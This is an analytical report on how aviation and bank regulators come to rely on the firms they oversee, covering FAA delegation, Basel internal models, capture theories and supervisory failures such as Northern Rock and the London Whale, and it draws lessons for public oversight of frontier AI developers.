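# Regulator expertise gaps in finance and aviation as precedents for AI oversight

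## How regulators come to rely on the firms they oversee

Governments ask public bodies to check products and firms whose failure could hurt many people, such as airliners, medicines and banks. The officials who do the checking usually know less about a product than the firm that made it. Aviation and banking regulators dealt with this partly by handing some of the checking to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, appoints engineers employed by the manufacturers to confirm that new designs meet its rules. Bank supervisors in many countries let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses.

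Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The staff argued that if a compliant aircraft model could have two fatal crashes in five months, the regulatory system needed repair.

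### How an aircraft design wins approval

The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) describes three approvals that come before an aircraft's first commercial flight. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate confirms that the factory can reproduce the design reliably. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

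The first of these requires most of the hard judgement. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies, and the FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that this particular design must meet. The manufacturer drafts plans stating which tests, analyses or simulations will prove compliance with each regulation, and FAA engineers decide whether those methods are sound. After ground and flight tests, a board meets to confirm that the design has satisfied every requirement. The process takes the FAA five to nine years for a wholly new type.

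The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* require the applicant to *show* compliance, explain to the FAA how it has done so, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA must then *find* compliance by examining the design and concluding, after all the tests, that the aircraft meets the requirements and has no feature that makes it unsafe. If a feature is so novel that the existing rules do not cover it, the FAA has to write special conditions for it, which it can do only if someone at the agency understands the feature well enough.

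The later airworthiness certificate requires much less review. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate qualifies "without further showing", although the FAA may inspect it. An inspector checks whether the aircraft matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Nobody reviews the design again, so a mistake in the type certificate affects every aircraft built to it.

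Delegation means that the regulator gives some of its own checking tasks to outsiders, often employees of the regulated firm, so the side that does the *showing* also does part of the *finding*. US law has long allowed this for all three certificates. In July 2026, for example, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA had been issuing some of the certificates in alternate weeks since September 2025, and the agency saw comparable production quality whichever of them signed. That is decent evidence about whether Boeing builds its aircraft to the approved design, but it has little bearing on whether Boeing's employees should judge the design itself. The agency now emphasises its own part in judging designs. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in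 August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or critical areas.

### How bank capital rules work

A bank promises depositors their money back while lending that money to people who may not repay it. Its capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs the losses when loans go bad. According to *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010), governments do not leave the amount of capital up to the bank because taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue and one bank's failure can spread losses through the wider economy.

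The simplest rule is a minimum ratio of capital to assets. It treats a safe government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike, so regulators added risk weights, which are percentages by which a bank multiplies the value of each loan before applying the capital requirement. If the requirement is 8 percent, a $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital at a weight of 100 percent and $4 million at a weight of 50 percent. Whoever chooses the weight therefore has a large influence on how much capital the bank must hold.

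At first, officials chose to rely on the firms they oversaw. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, agreed a common set of capital rules. In 1996 it extended them to losses from changing market prices and gave banks a choice of two methods, which *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) traces in detail. A bank could apply the committee's standard charges, or it could use its own internal model if its supervisor explicitly approved and the bank met conditions on management oversight, statistical parameters, stress testing and outside validation. The next version of the rules, Basel II, extended the choice to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay. Banks had a good reason to seek approval because the models typically produced lower capital charges than the standard method did.

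Many of these models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. For example, an American company that holds a foreign government's bond loses money if rising interest rates lower the bond's price or if the foreign currency weakens. The model uses past prices to estimate how large each loss could plausibly be and how closely the two move together, then combines these estimates into one figure. The modeller makes choices that can change this figure considerably, such as how many years of past prices to use, and a supervisor who approves the model accepts those choices.

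Approving a bank's model resembles finding that an aircraft design complies with the rules, but the supervisor must also keep checking the model's output after approving it. An aircraft design stays largely fixed after certification, while a bank's portfolio changes daily and its model keeps producing new figures. Supervision here means continuing scrutiny of a firm by officials who have powers to obtain information and discretion over what to demand, whereas rule-making sets the standards that bind every firm.

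Internal models moved much of the decision from rule-makers to supervisors. With fixed weights, the rule-makers had to understand risk, while bank examiners mainly checked that the bank had applied the weights correctly. An examiner reviewing an internal model has to be able to argue with the person who built it. Aviation has a similar problem. *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a 1980 National Academies study of the FAA, found that headquarters staff wrote the rules while regional offices certified the designs, and held that the two jobs required equivalent expertise.

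### Why regulators leaned on industry

Regulators rely on firms partly because of the volume of work. Lockheed told the 1980 committee that certifying one new wide-body aircraft would involve about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and 1,600 hours of test flights. New aircraft types are also a small part of the FAA's work. Between 2013 and 2017, it issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing designs, and 10,340 approvals for new parts, according to the Department of Transportation (2020). In 2019 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing had about 40 staff.

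*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that more staff would not solve the problem. Judging a complex machine takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working on the machine itself and outside officials cannot get from documents. Downer's example is a seemingly simple safety test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots. Critics replied that the test should use 250 knots, because aircraft may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA answered that the slower bird is the harsher test, because a fan blade is more likely to take the heaviest slice of it at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. On Downer's account, rules cannot settle such disputes, so regulators assess the people who build the technology instead of the technology itself, and delegate to engineers they trust.

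The National Academies committee was more hopeful. It accepted that FAA staff could never match a manufacturer's knowledge of details, but didn't think they needed to. It thought a fairly small group of first-rate specialists could meet the manufacturer at key points in the design, ask penetrating questions, look at a sample of the data and judge the main concepts. If Downer is right, some reliance on industry is permanent and the regulator's main task is to choose and watch its delegates well, whereas the committee's view implies that much of the reliance comes from failing to recruit and keep a few dozen of the right people.

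Regulators have struggled to recruit specialists. The committee complained of civil service rules that held back specialists who did not want to become managers, and of the cost of living near the Los Angeles manufacturers. In finance, McNamara and colleagues note that government agencies have difficulty hiring people who understand risk modelling, a skill for which banks pay well. In 2007 the FAA asked for authority to charge manufacturers for certification work, as other agencies do for testing drugs. Congress had not granted it by 2019, and the agency continued to rely on delegation.

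Regulators also benefited from relying on firms. Manufacturers pay the outsiders to whom the FAA delegates, known as designees, so the agency gains experienced engineers cheaply. The FAA says delegation multiplies the technical expertise that goes into each approval. Delegation probably saves time as well, since Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals now take longer than ever, partly because of extra FAA scrutiny under a 2020 law. Bank regulators wanted capital requirements that followed the actual risks of increasingly complicated banks, and they feared that crude standard charges would discourage banks from developing better risk management. Weber describes the models as an attempt to bridge an information gap between banks and their regulators. He concludes that the attempt exposed the regulators to regulatory capture, in which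 regulation bends toward the interests of the regulated firms.

Claims Journal (2019) cites a figure from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, that designees perform more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities. The Department of Transportation has maintained that the FAA makes all the key decisions. These statements could both be true, since the percentage counts activities regardless of their importance. But an internal FAA review from 1989, which Downer cites, suggests that the FAA had begun to delegate key decisions too. FAA staff had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because they did not know the system well enough to verify it. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, although nine years earlier the approval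 of test proposals had been among the tasks the FAA kept for itself.

The 1980 committee considered the conflict of interest and judged designees "not only appropriate but indispensable". It reasoned that engineers care about their professional reputation, the company would want most of the same checks anyway, FAA staff supervise the designees, and the FAA keeps the most critical decisions. The last two reasons hold only if FAA staff are skilled enough to supervise designees and make those decisions. The committee also found that in most cases FAA staff gave designees' reports only a cursory review.

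### Four parts of the expertise gap

The expertise gap is the difference between what a firm knows about its own product and what its regulator can assess for itself. It has four parts, which people often treat as one.

Regulators rely on the firms they oversee partly because they have too few staff. In 1980, a typical FAA team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom had other duties, while Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its new 767 at the peak.

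Skill: the staff cannot judge the work. The 1980 committee found industry engineers more competent, and more up to date, than their FAA counterparts.

A regulator's staff can miss important information when the firm does not disclose it. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management among the causes of the 737 MAX crashes.

Regulatory staff lack authority when their superiors overrule their findings or fail to act on them. FAA engineers and inspectors told the 1980 committee that they expected no backing if they went beyond the exact wording of a regulation.

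The distinction is useful because the problems need different remedies. Hiring helps with a shortage of staff, and with a shortage of skill if the recruits are good. It doesn't help an engineer whose manager sides with the manufacturer. Requiring firms to disclose more documents can make things worse for a small staff that already skims what it receives.

### The same question for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, design the training, keep the records, run most of the tests and largely control what outsiders can examine. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office have to decide how much of the developers' own testing to accept. AI has few settled standards to check that testing against, whereas aviation and banking regulators had them, however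 imperfect. The 747-400 case is worrying here because delegation went furthest where the technology was newest, and in frontier AI nearly all of it is new. AI developers also cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, whereas Boeing's engineers could in principle explain how their flight computer worked. An oversight body that knew everything the developer knows would therefore still not fully understand the model's behavior.

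There are several kinds of evidence on what reliance leads to, each with different weaknesses. Theories of regulation explain how well-meaning officials come to approve things they cannot assess, but not how often this happens. Official inquiries can trace who knew what and when. However, inquiries follow disasters, so a regulator that relied just as heavily on a firm but had no accident rarely faces one. Statistical studies of banks partly correct for this because they can include banks that came through unharmed, but they have to reduce good supervision to something countable. Comparisons between countries give some idea of how much a second, independent review of the same product helps. Reforms are the closest thing to an experiment, but governments seldom change one thing at a time. The record for AI is short, and the firmest evidence concerns staff, pay and access, which indicate how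 large the expertise gap is but reveal little about the harm it does. Applying the older cases to AI means arguing by analogy, and the strength of the argument depends on how far AI shares the conditions that made reliance dangerous in those cases.

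## Theories of why regulators approve what they cannot assess

An official who cannot follow a firm's argument could refuse approval, ask for a simpler argument or admit to not understanding. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why a bank regulator might approve anyway. In the model, the regulator wants both to make the right decision and to look competent, and is not influenced by bribes or the prospect of a job at the bank.

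### The regulator who will not admit confusion

In the model, a bank is either good or bad, and a bad one is more likely to get into financial distress. The bank knows which it is, while the regulator knows only how common each kind is. The regulator must decide whether to tighten regulation. Tightening has a cost for society, since banks may lend less, and is worthwhile only for bad banks. In the paper's numerical example, half of all banks are good. A good bank has a 20 percent chance of distress and a bad one 80 percent. Tightening costs 4.4 units, and distress at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Without further information, the chance of distress is 50 percent, so leaving the bank alone has an expected cost of 5 and the regulator tightens. It would leave the bank alone if it became at least 60 percent sure the bank was good, because the expected cost would then be no more than 4.4.

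The bank moves first, by searching for an argument against regulation. Hakenes and Schnabel model the search as drawing balls from an urn, where a green ball is evidence that the bank is safe and a red ball is evidence that it isn't. Green balls make up four-fifths of a good bank's urn but only a fifth of a bad bank's. The bank can put back the red balls and show the regulator a single green one, so even a bad bank will find a favourable argument if it searches long enough. But each draw costs money, and a bad bank needs four times as many draws on average as a good one, which is too expensive for many bad banks. A green ball therefore gives the regulator some information, even though the bank picked it.

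Arguments also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank can produce arguments only up to its own level of sophistication, S, and the regulator accepts only arguments above some minimum, k. Requiring complexity makes acceptable arguments rarer and so more informative. If a bank has a probability p of avoiding distress and pays c for each draw, its expected cost of finding an acceptable argument is c / [p(S − k)]. It searches if regulation would cost it more than that. In the example, S is 0.7 and k settles at about 0.43. The equations imply that about 99 percent of good banks and 66 percent of bad ones search. Of the banks that present an argument, 60 percent are good, which is just enough to persuade the regulator.

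Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that half of the regulators are weaker than the bank and can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. This limit does no harm by itself, because a weak regulator who admits it accepts simpler arguments, with a complexity between 0.23 and 0.5. That range is as wide as the expert's, so the same banks find it worthwhile to search, and the weak regulator's decisions are as good as the expert's.

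The harm comes when a regulator's future salary depends on how sophisticated other people think the regulator is. A bank may then present a bad argument that is too complex for a weak regulator to assess. An expert would spot the flaw and regulate the bank, but a weak regulator can't tell whether the argument is good. Regulating the bank without refuting its argument would reveal this weakness, because an expert would either have accepted the argument or explained what was wrong with it. Approving the bank reveals much less, since suspicion grows only if the bank gets into trouble, and even then some doubt remains because experts also approve banks that later fail. Every weak regulator approves the bank if reputation is valuable enough, and only some do if it is worth less.

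With the example's values, the equations imply that an expert regulator leaves about 66 percent of bad banks unregulated and a weak one about 95 percent. As banks become more sophisticated, the weak regulator does worse, until the banks it approves are no safer than banks in general. Hakenes and Schnabel chose the values to illustrate the model and did not test it on data, so these percentages are not empirical estimates.

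The finding that a regulator's ignorance is harmless if the regulator admits it depends on the generous assumption that simple arguments are as good as complex ones and as easy to find. In the urn model, a bank can therefore always offer an argument that a weak regulator can understand. But a bank with an intricate portfolio, or a manufacturer with a new kind of flight computer, may have no simple proof of safety. A regulator who admitted confusion would then still have to choose between refusing approval and trusting the firm.

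Hakenes and Schnabel propose simplifying rules to leave less room for argument, paying enough to compete with banks for risk experts, and protecting regulators from career pressure. The last proposal follows most directly from their model, but they discuss it least.

Regulators can lack information as well as skill. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) considers a bank that can build several models of its risks and choose which ones to reveal. The regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank, but monitoring leads the bank to produce less information, so closer scrutiny is partly self-defeating even when the examiners are skilled.

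### Approving or refusing what one does not understand

As a simpler illustration, not taken from Hakenes and Schnabel, suppose that 100 firms, 20 of them unsafe, apply for approval and that each makes a complex case. The regulator exposes a bad case only if it understands the case. It can either approve or refuse the ones it does not understand.

| Cases the regulator understands | What it does with the rest | Unsafe firms approved | Safe firms refused |
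|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | Approves them | 2 | 0 |
| 90 percent | Refuses them | 0 | 8 |
| 50 percent | Approves them | 10 | 0 |
| 50 percent | Refuses them | 0 | 40 |

A regulator that refuses the cases it doesn't understand turns away four safe firms for every unsafe one it stops, at either level of skill, because there are four times as many safe firms. Whether refusal is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe firm than to turn away a safe one. Greater skill reduces the number of mistakes, so being strict is an easier choice for a regulator that understands 90 percent of cases than for one that understands half.

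The calculation probably understates how many unsafe firms the approving regulator lets in, because it assumes that their cases are no harder to understand than other firms' cases. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, bad banks have the most to gain from an argument that the regulator can't follow. If unsafe firms chose such arguments, the regulator would approve more than 10 of them.

### Competing for the same workers

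Hakenes and Schnabel assume that some regulators are weaker than the banks. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, try to explain why. In their model, regulators are less skilled than bankers even when agencies have large budgets, because regulatory work offers benefits besides pay that are worth roughly the same to skilled and unskilled workers. For example, regulators may believe in public service or learn things that help them later in their careers.

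In Bond and Glode's example, a high-skill worker succeeds at two-thirds of tasks and a low-skill worker at one-third, whether they work for a bank or an agency. Banks pay the high-skill worker 200 and the low-skill worker 100. Working as a regulator has a benefit worth 50, net of what a banker could expect to gain from misconduct, so an agency can hire them for 150 and 50. The high-skill worker is twice as productive but costs the agency three times as much. With a budget of 300, the agency could hire two high-skill workers and expect 1.3 successful investigations, or six low-skill workers and expect 2. It therefore hires high-skill workers only after it has run out of low-skill ones.

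An agency with a bigger budget therefore hires more staff before it hires better staff. When banking becomes more profitable, the agency loses people, starting with its most skilled, and misconduct rises because bankers are less likely to get caught. In an extended version of the model, young regulators gain skills on the job, and those who become highly skilled leave for banks. Closing this "revolving door" could backfire, because the agency would have to pay young recruits more if the job no longer led to a banking career.

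Bond and Glode argue that hiring less skilled workers is efficient because it gets the most investigations out of a given budget. They acknowledge that this requires workers of different skill to be able to partly substitute for one another. That seems reasonable for checking many bankers for fraud, but much less plausible for judging one bank's internal model, because six examiners who can't follow the mathematics can't replace one who can. Hakenes and Schnabel's advice to compete for the brightest experts makes more sense for that kind of work. The 1980 National Academies committee similarly wanted a small group of first-rate specialists at the FAA.

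### Cultural capture

The officials in these models deliberately pursue their own interests. Kwak, a law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that officials also absorb an industry's outlook without intending to, and may sincerely believe they are serving the public. He calls this cultural capture and attributes it to identity, status and relationships.

Identity matters because people trust those they regard as members of their own group, even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," answered the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator.

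People also defer to those of higher status. In one experiment, participants made more generous offers to people the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. Before the 2008 crisis, finance had wealth, glamour and the support of several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of value at risk had to choose between old capital rules that everyone knew were crude and a new method that famous economists supported. Hakenes and Schnabel would expect such a regulator to approve the new method for fear of looking foolish, whereas in Kwak's account the regulator could approve it out of respect.

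Relationships influence regulators because people dislike disappointing those they meet regularly. While US regulators were writing new rules after the crisis, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, estimated that more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where the issues are technically complex, because officials who cannot judge a question on its merits rely on people they trust. Kay, in *The Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, goes further and argues that complexity and capture reinforce each other. Once only a few people understand the rules, regulators and the banks' compliance staff come to share a vocabulary and then a view of the world. The complicated rules that result suit large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance.

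The evidence for cultural capture is suggestive at best. Experiments show that people favour their own group and defer to status, but mostly in games with small stakes, which differ greatly from approving a bank's model. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes are each enough to explain them.

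*Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber, 2012) argues that financial markets have become so complex that even honest and determined regulators must depend on the industry for information. The industry then does part of the regulators' work while keeping its own interests. Weber calls this "complexity capture", and it explains the same outcome without relying on ambition or social ties. The FAA's delegation of the 747-400's flight management computer fits the description.

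### What counts as capture

"Capture" is a very broad term if it includes what happens to honest regulators. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) calls the idea "much-abused". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which includes Kwak's chapter, adds conditions to the usual definition. Regulation must shift consistently or repeatedly from the public interest toward the industry's, and the industry must intend the shift and act to cause it. Under this definition, a single bad approval would not be capture, and neither would the FAA's delegation of the 747-400 computer unless Boeing had worked to bring it about.

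To meet this standard, a critic has to say what the public interest required and then show that regulators abandoned it at the industry's urging. Showing that firms got what they wanted is not enough. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. The closest case they offer is the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which controlled US air fares and routes.

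Carpenter and Moss have good reasons to be strict about evidence of capture. Writers on capture often cite an 1892 letter, which Kay quotes as perhaps the first expression of the idea. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, because it would come to take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only one interested lawyer's prediction. In another supposedly classic case, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the range of broadcast frequencies, which protected existing stations from competition. A chapter in their volume found essentially no evidence of capture, since listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

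In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter distinguish capture that raises barriers against new competitors from "corrosive" capture, in which firms try to weaken or escape regulation. They think corrosive capture is now more common, and it is the kind that matters for safety approvals.

Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if it makes the regulation do more harm than good, and weak if the regulation is still worth having. If any net benefit is enough to justify a regulation, capture is weak as long as it reduces the regulation's value by less than its net benefit. For example, a regulation with benefits of 100 and costs of 60 has a net benefit of 40, so capture that reduces its value by 30 is weak and capture that reduces it by 50 is strong. Strong capture is a reason to abolish the regulation or replace the regulator, while weak capture calls for repairs. Moss and Carpenter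 suspect that strong capture is rare, but this is a judgement from case studies, not a measurement.

By this test, the regulator in the 100-firm illustration that approves whatever it doesn't understand could still be worth having. Even at 50 percent, it stops 10 of the 20 unsafe firms. The answer changes if customers and investors treat its approval as proof of safety and stop doing their own checks, because the false reassurance then counts as a harm.

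Reiss (2014) objects to calling close ties between regulators and industry "capture", because the word condemns them in advance and hides their benefits. A theoretical chapter by Nolan McCarty in Carpenter and Moss's volume supports part of this objection. In complex fields, regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest may still make decisions that favour industry, because they need its information. The public may still be better off with those decisions than with a ban or no regulation.

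### Telling the explanations apart

Each theory predicts something that researchers could look for, but more ordinary explanations often predict it too.

| Theory | What one would expect to see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking foolish (Hakenes and Schnabel) | Approvals become more common as cases get harder to follow, and staff seldom admit confusion | Political orders to approve; officials who honestly find the case convincing |
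| Competition for workers (Bond and Glode) | The best staff leave during booms, and misconduct rises | Political limits on pay and budgets; investors who check less carefully in good times |
| Cultural capture (Kwak) | Officials share the industry's views even when they have no wish to work there | Lobbying; politicians who appoint people with those views |
| Complexity capture (Weber) | Decisions favour firms most where firms supply most of the information | Lobbying; honest error |

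Lobbying is especially hard to separate from the other theories. Hakenes and Schnabel describe their model as a special case of lobbying, and the relationships Kwak describes form partly in meetings with lobbyists. Evidence that regulators met often with lobbyists is therefore consistent with almost every theory here.

Political orders are a serious alternative explanation. Kwak accepts that presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who already favoured looser financial regulation. In Carpenter and Moss's volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer study the US mine safety agency and find that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the mining industry's influence.

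Regulators can always make honest errors, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Kwak asks why financial regulators before the crisis erred in the industry's favour, since some random errors would have been too strict. This is a fair objection to random error, but a weaker one to Weber's account, in which honest regulators lean toward the firms because the firms supply the facts.

A better test would compare officials who face the same kind of case but have different amounts to lose. If Hakenes and Schnabel are right, an official close to retirement should admit confusion more readily than an ambitious junior colleague, whereas Weber's account gives no reason to expect a difference. Written records can also help, but they are likely to reveal overruled findings more readily than hidden confusion, because an examiner who is overruled may leave an objection on file as well as the approval.

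## What inquiries into bank supervision found

Bank supervision is confidential, so the public seldom learns what examiners knew unless a bank fails. Since 1991, US law has required an inspector general to investigate each failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund (Tarullo, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, 2026). Most of these investigations concern small banks, because governments have usually rescued the large ones. The few inquiries into big banks allow a rough test of whether supervisors mainly lack expertise. If they do, the worst failures should involve risks that examiners tried to understand and couldn't.

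### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets instead of savers' deposits. Those markets seized up in August 2007, and the next month the bank's depositors queued in the street to withdraw their money. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. A month later its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), published a summary of its internal auditors' findings.

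According to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock*, the auditors criticised inadequate staffing, high turnover and infrequent contact with the bank's managers. The FSA carried out a formal risk review of the bank in February 2006. In the 18 months between that review and the start of the crisis, it held only one set of "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, a trade-press column in EMAG's *Media stories* reports. A House of Commons committee had already found that the FSA "did not allocate sufficient resources or time", as quoted in Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*.

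Supervision of Northern Rock had problems that more staff would not have fixed. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that the auditors compared the Northern Rock team with the teams for five other firms. The papers that went to the 2006 review panel met the FSA's requirements, which did not include any serious financial analysis, and no one had kept formal records of key meetings. The panel received its colleagues' conclusions without the details behind them and used them to decide how closely to watch the bank. It then lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three.

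The auditors wanted risk specialists on supervisory teams, so they evidently thought skill was part of the problem. But the bank's weakness was easy to understand, since a bank that must keep renewing short-term loans is in trouble when its lenders stop lending. The first failing listed in the FSA's statement, in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*, was that the team had not followed up "rigorously" with managers on this vulnerability as markets changed, and the wording suggests that somebody had noticed it.

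In June 2007 the FSA also approved Northern Rock's use of its own credit-risk models. This lowered the capital the bank had to hold, and the following month it announced a higher dividend. The models estimated the risk that home buyers would default. The bank got into trouble because its own lenders stopped lending to it, a risk the FSA could not have found by checking the credit models, however thoroughly.

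Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. The FSA's board said it was "by no means the case" that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) quotes the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, as calling the question impossible to judge. The board and Sants both had an interest in that answer, but it is plausible. A supervisor who saw the danger in 2006 would have had to persuade a profitable, fast-growing bank to shrink.

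### Deference at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises banks, and complaints about its supervision before 2008 are mainly about reluctance to act. Richard Spillenkothen directed banking supervision at the Federal Reserve Board from 1991 to 2006. In a 2010 paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crisis, he wrote that supervisors knew that early, forceful action against a badly managed but profitable bank could seem heavy-handed, bad for lending, or out of step with the Fed's public position. On this account, examiners could recognise poor management and still hesitate because they doubted that anyone would thank them for acting. Spillenkothen knew the organisation well, but he was explaining failures on his own watch, which gave him a reason to stress pressures he couldn't control.

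In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its performance. ProMarket quotes the finding of his report, which was confidential at first, that in the view of a number of people, supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in finding and pursuing problems. Examiners stationed inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that a non-confrontational style helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

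Their belief was partly reasonable, because an examiner who antagonises a bank may learn less from it. But examiners who keep the bankers' goodwill by never pressing them on anything don't act on what they learn. Getting more information can therefore conflict with using authority, at least when the information depends on the firm's cooperation.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, without offering an argument, and that he refused. The remark is one person's view. Beim gathered staff opinion after a disaster, when people are quick to see earlier caution as weakness, and he did not measure how often examiners had backed down.

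Secret recordings document one such episode more directly. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner, concluded that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. ProMarket describes a recording in which her supervisor tries to change her mind and asks, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" The New York Fed later fired her. She sued, alleging that her finding was the reason, and a judge dismissed the suit on legal grounds. The recording shows a superior pressing an examiner to soften a conclusion, though it does not establish who was right about Goldman's policy. Such pressure is a different problem from an examiner being unable to reach a conclusion.

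Officials had promised better supervision. According to *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a Federal Reserve official told U.S. senators in 2011 that supervisors raised significant concerns "forcefully" with the managers of complex firms and tracked their progress. By then JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was building up the trades that would test its supervisors.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of its London traders held such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. Modelling mattered more here than in the other failures, because the bank's value at risk (VaR) measure was misleading about how much it could lose.

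For example, suppose a trading desk holds $1 billion of securities. The standard deviation of their daily price changes, a measure of a typical day's movement, is 0.5 percent. If the changes follow a bell curve, the desk will lose more than 1.65 standard deviations, or 0.825 percent, on about one day in 20, so its VaR at the 95 percent level is $8.25 million. The bank then adopts a model that estimates the standard deviation at 0.25 percent. VaR drops to about $4.1 million, although the desk has not sold anything. The desk can now double its holdings to $2 billion without exceeding a VaR limit of $8.25 million. But if the old estimate was right, its true VaR is then $16.5 million. Even a correct VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days could be, only the loss at which the worst 5 percent of days begin.

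The losses arose in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In January 2012 the office's trading pushed VaR above the bank's limit. At the end of the month the bank moved the office to a new model, which cut the office's reported VaR by about half. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the face value of the credit derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. In April, JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

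JPMorgan's investigators later found that staff had operated the new model by manually copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility.

Anyone who checked that formula could have found the mistake with school arithmetic. Proving from the result alone that something was wrong would have been harder, because competent modellers' results can differ by a factor of two. McNamara and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Basel Committee gave 17 banks the same hypothetical portfolios. For one of the two most diversified portfolios, the banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from €8.6 million to €18.5 million. Still, a person doesn't need to understand the mathematics to ask why a figure halved just after a trading office broke its limit.

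The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. In January, the bank notified the OCC of the breach and of a new model that would reduce VaR. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC did not challenge the model or investigate the repeated breaches of the Chief Investment Office's risk limits, which numbered more than 330 in the first four months of the year.

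The bank also left the office's results out of regular reports to the OCC, and examiners were slow to notice the omission. It told the agency that it planned to shrink the portfolio while the traders were enlarging it. The subcommittee could compel the bank to hand over documents and had no part in supervising it, so its account of who told whom what deserves more trust than an agency's review of itself.

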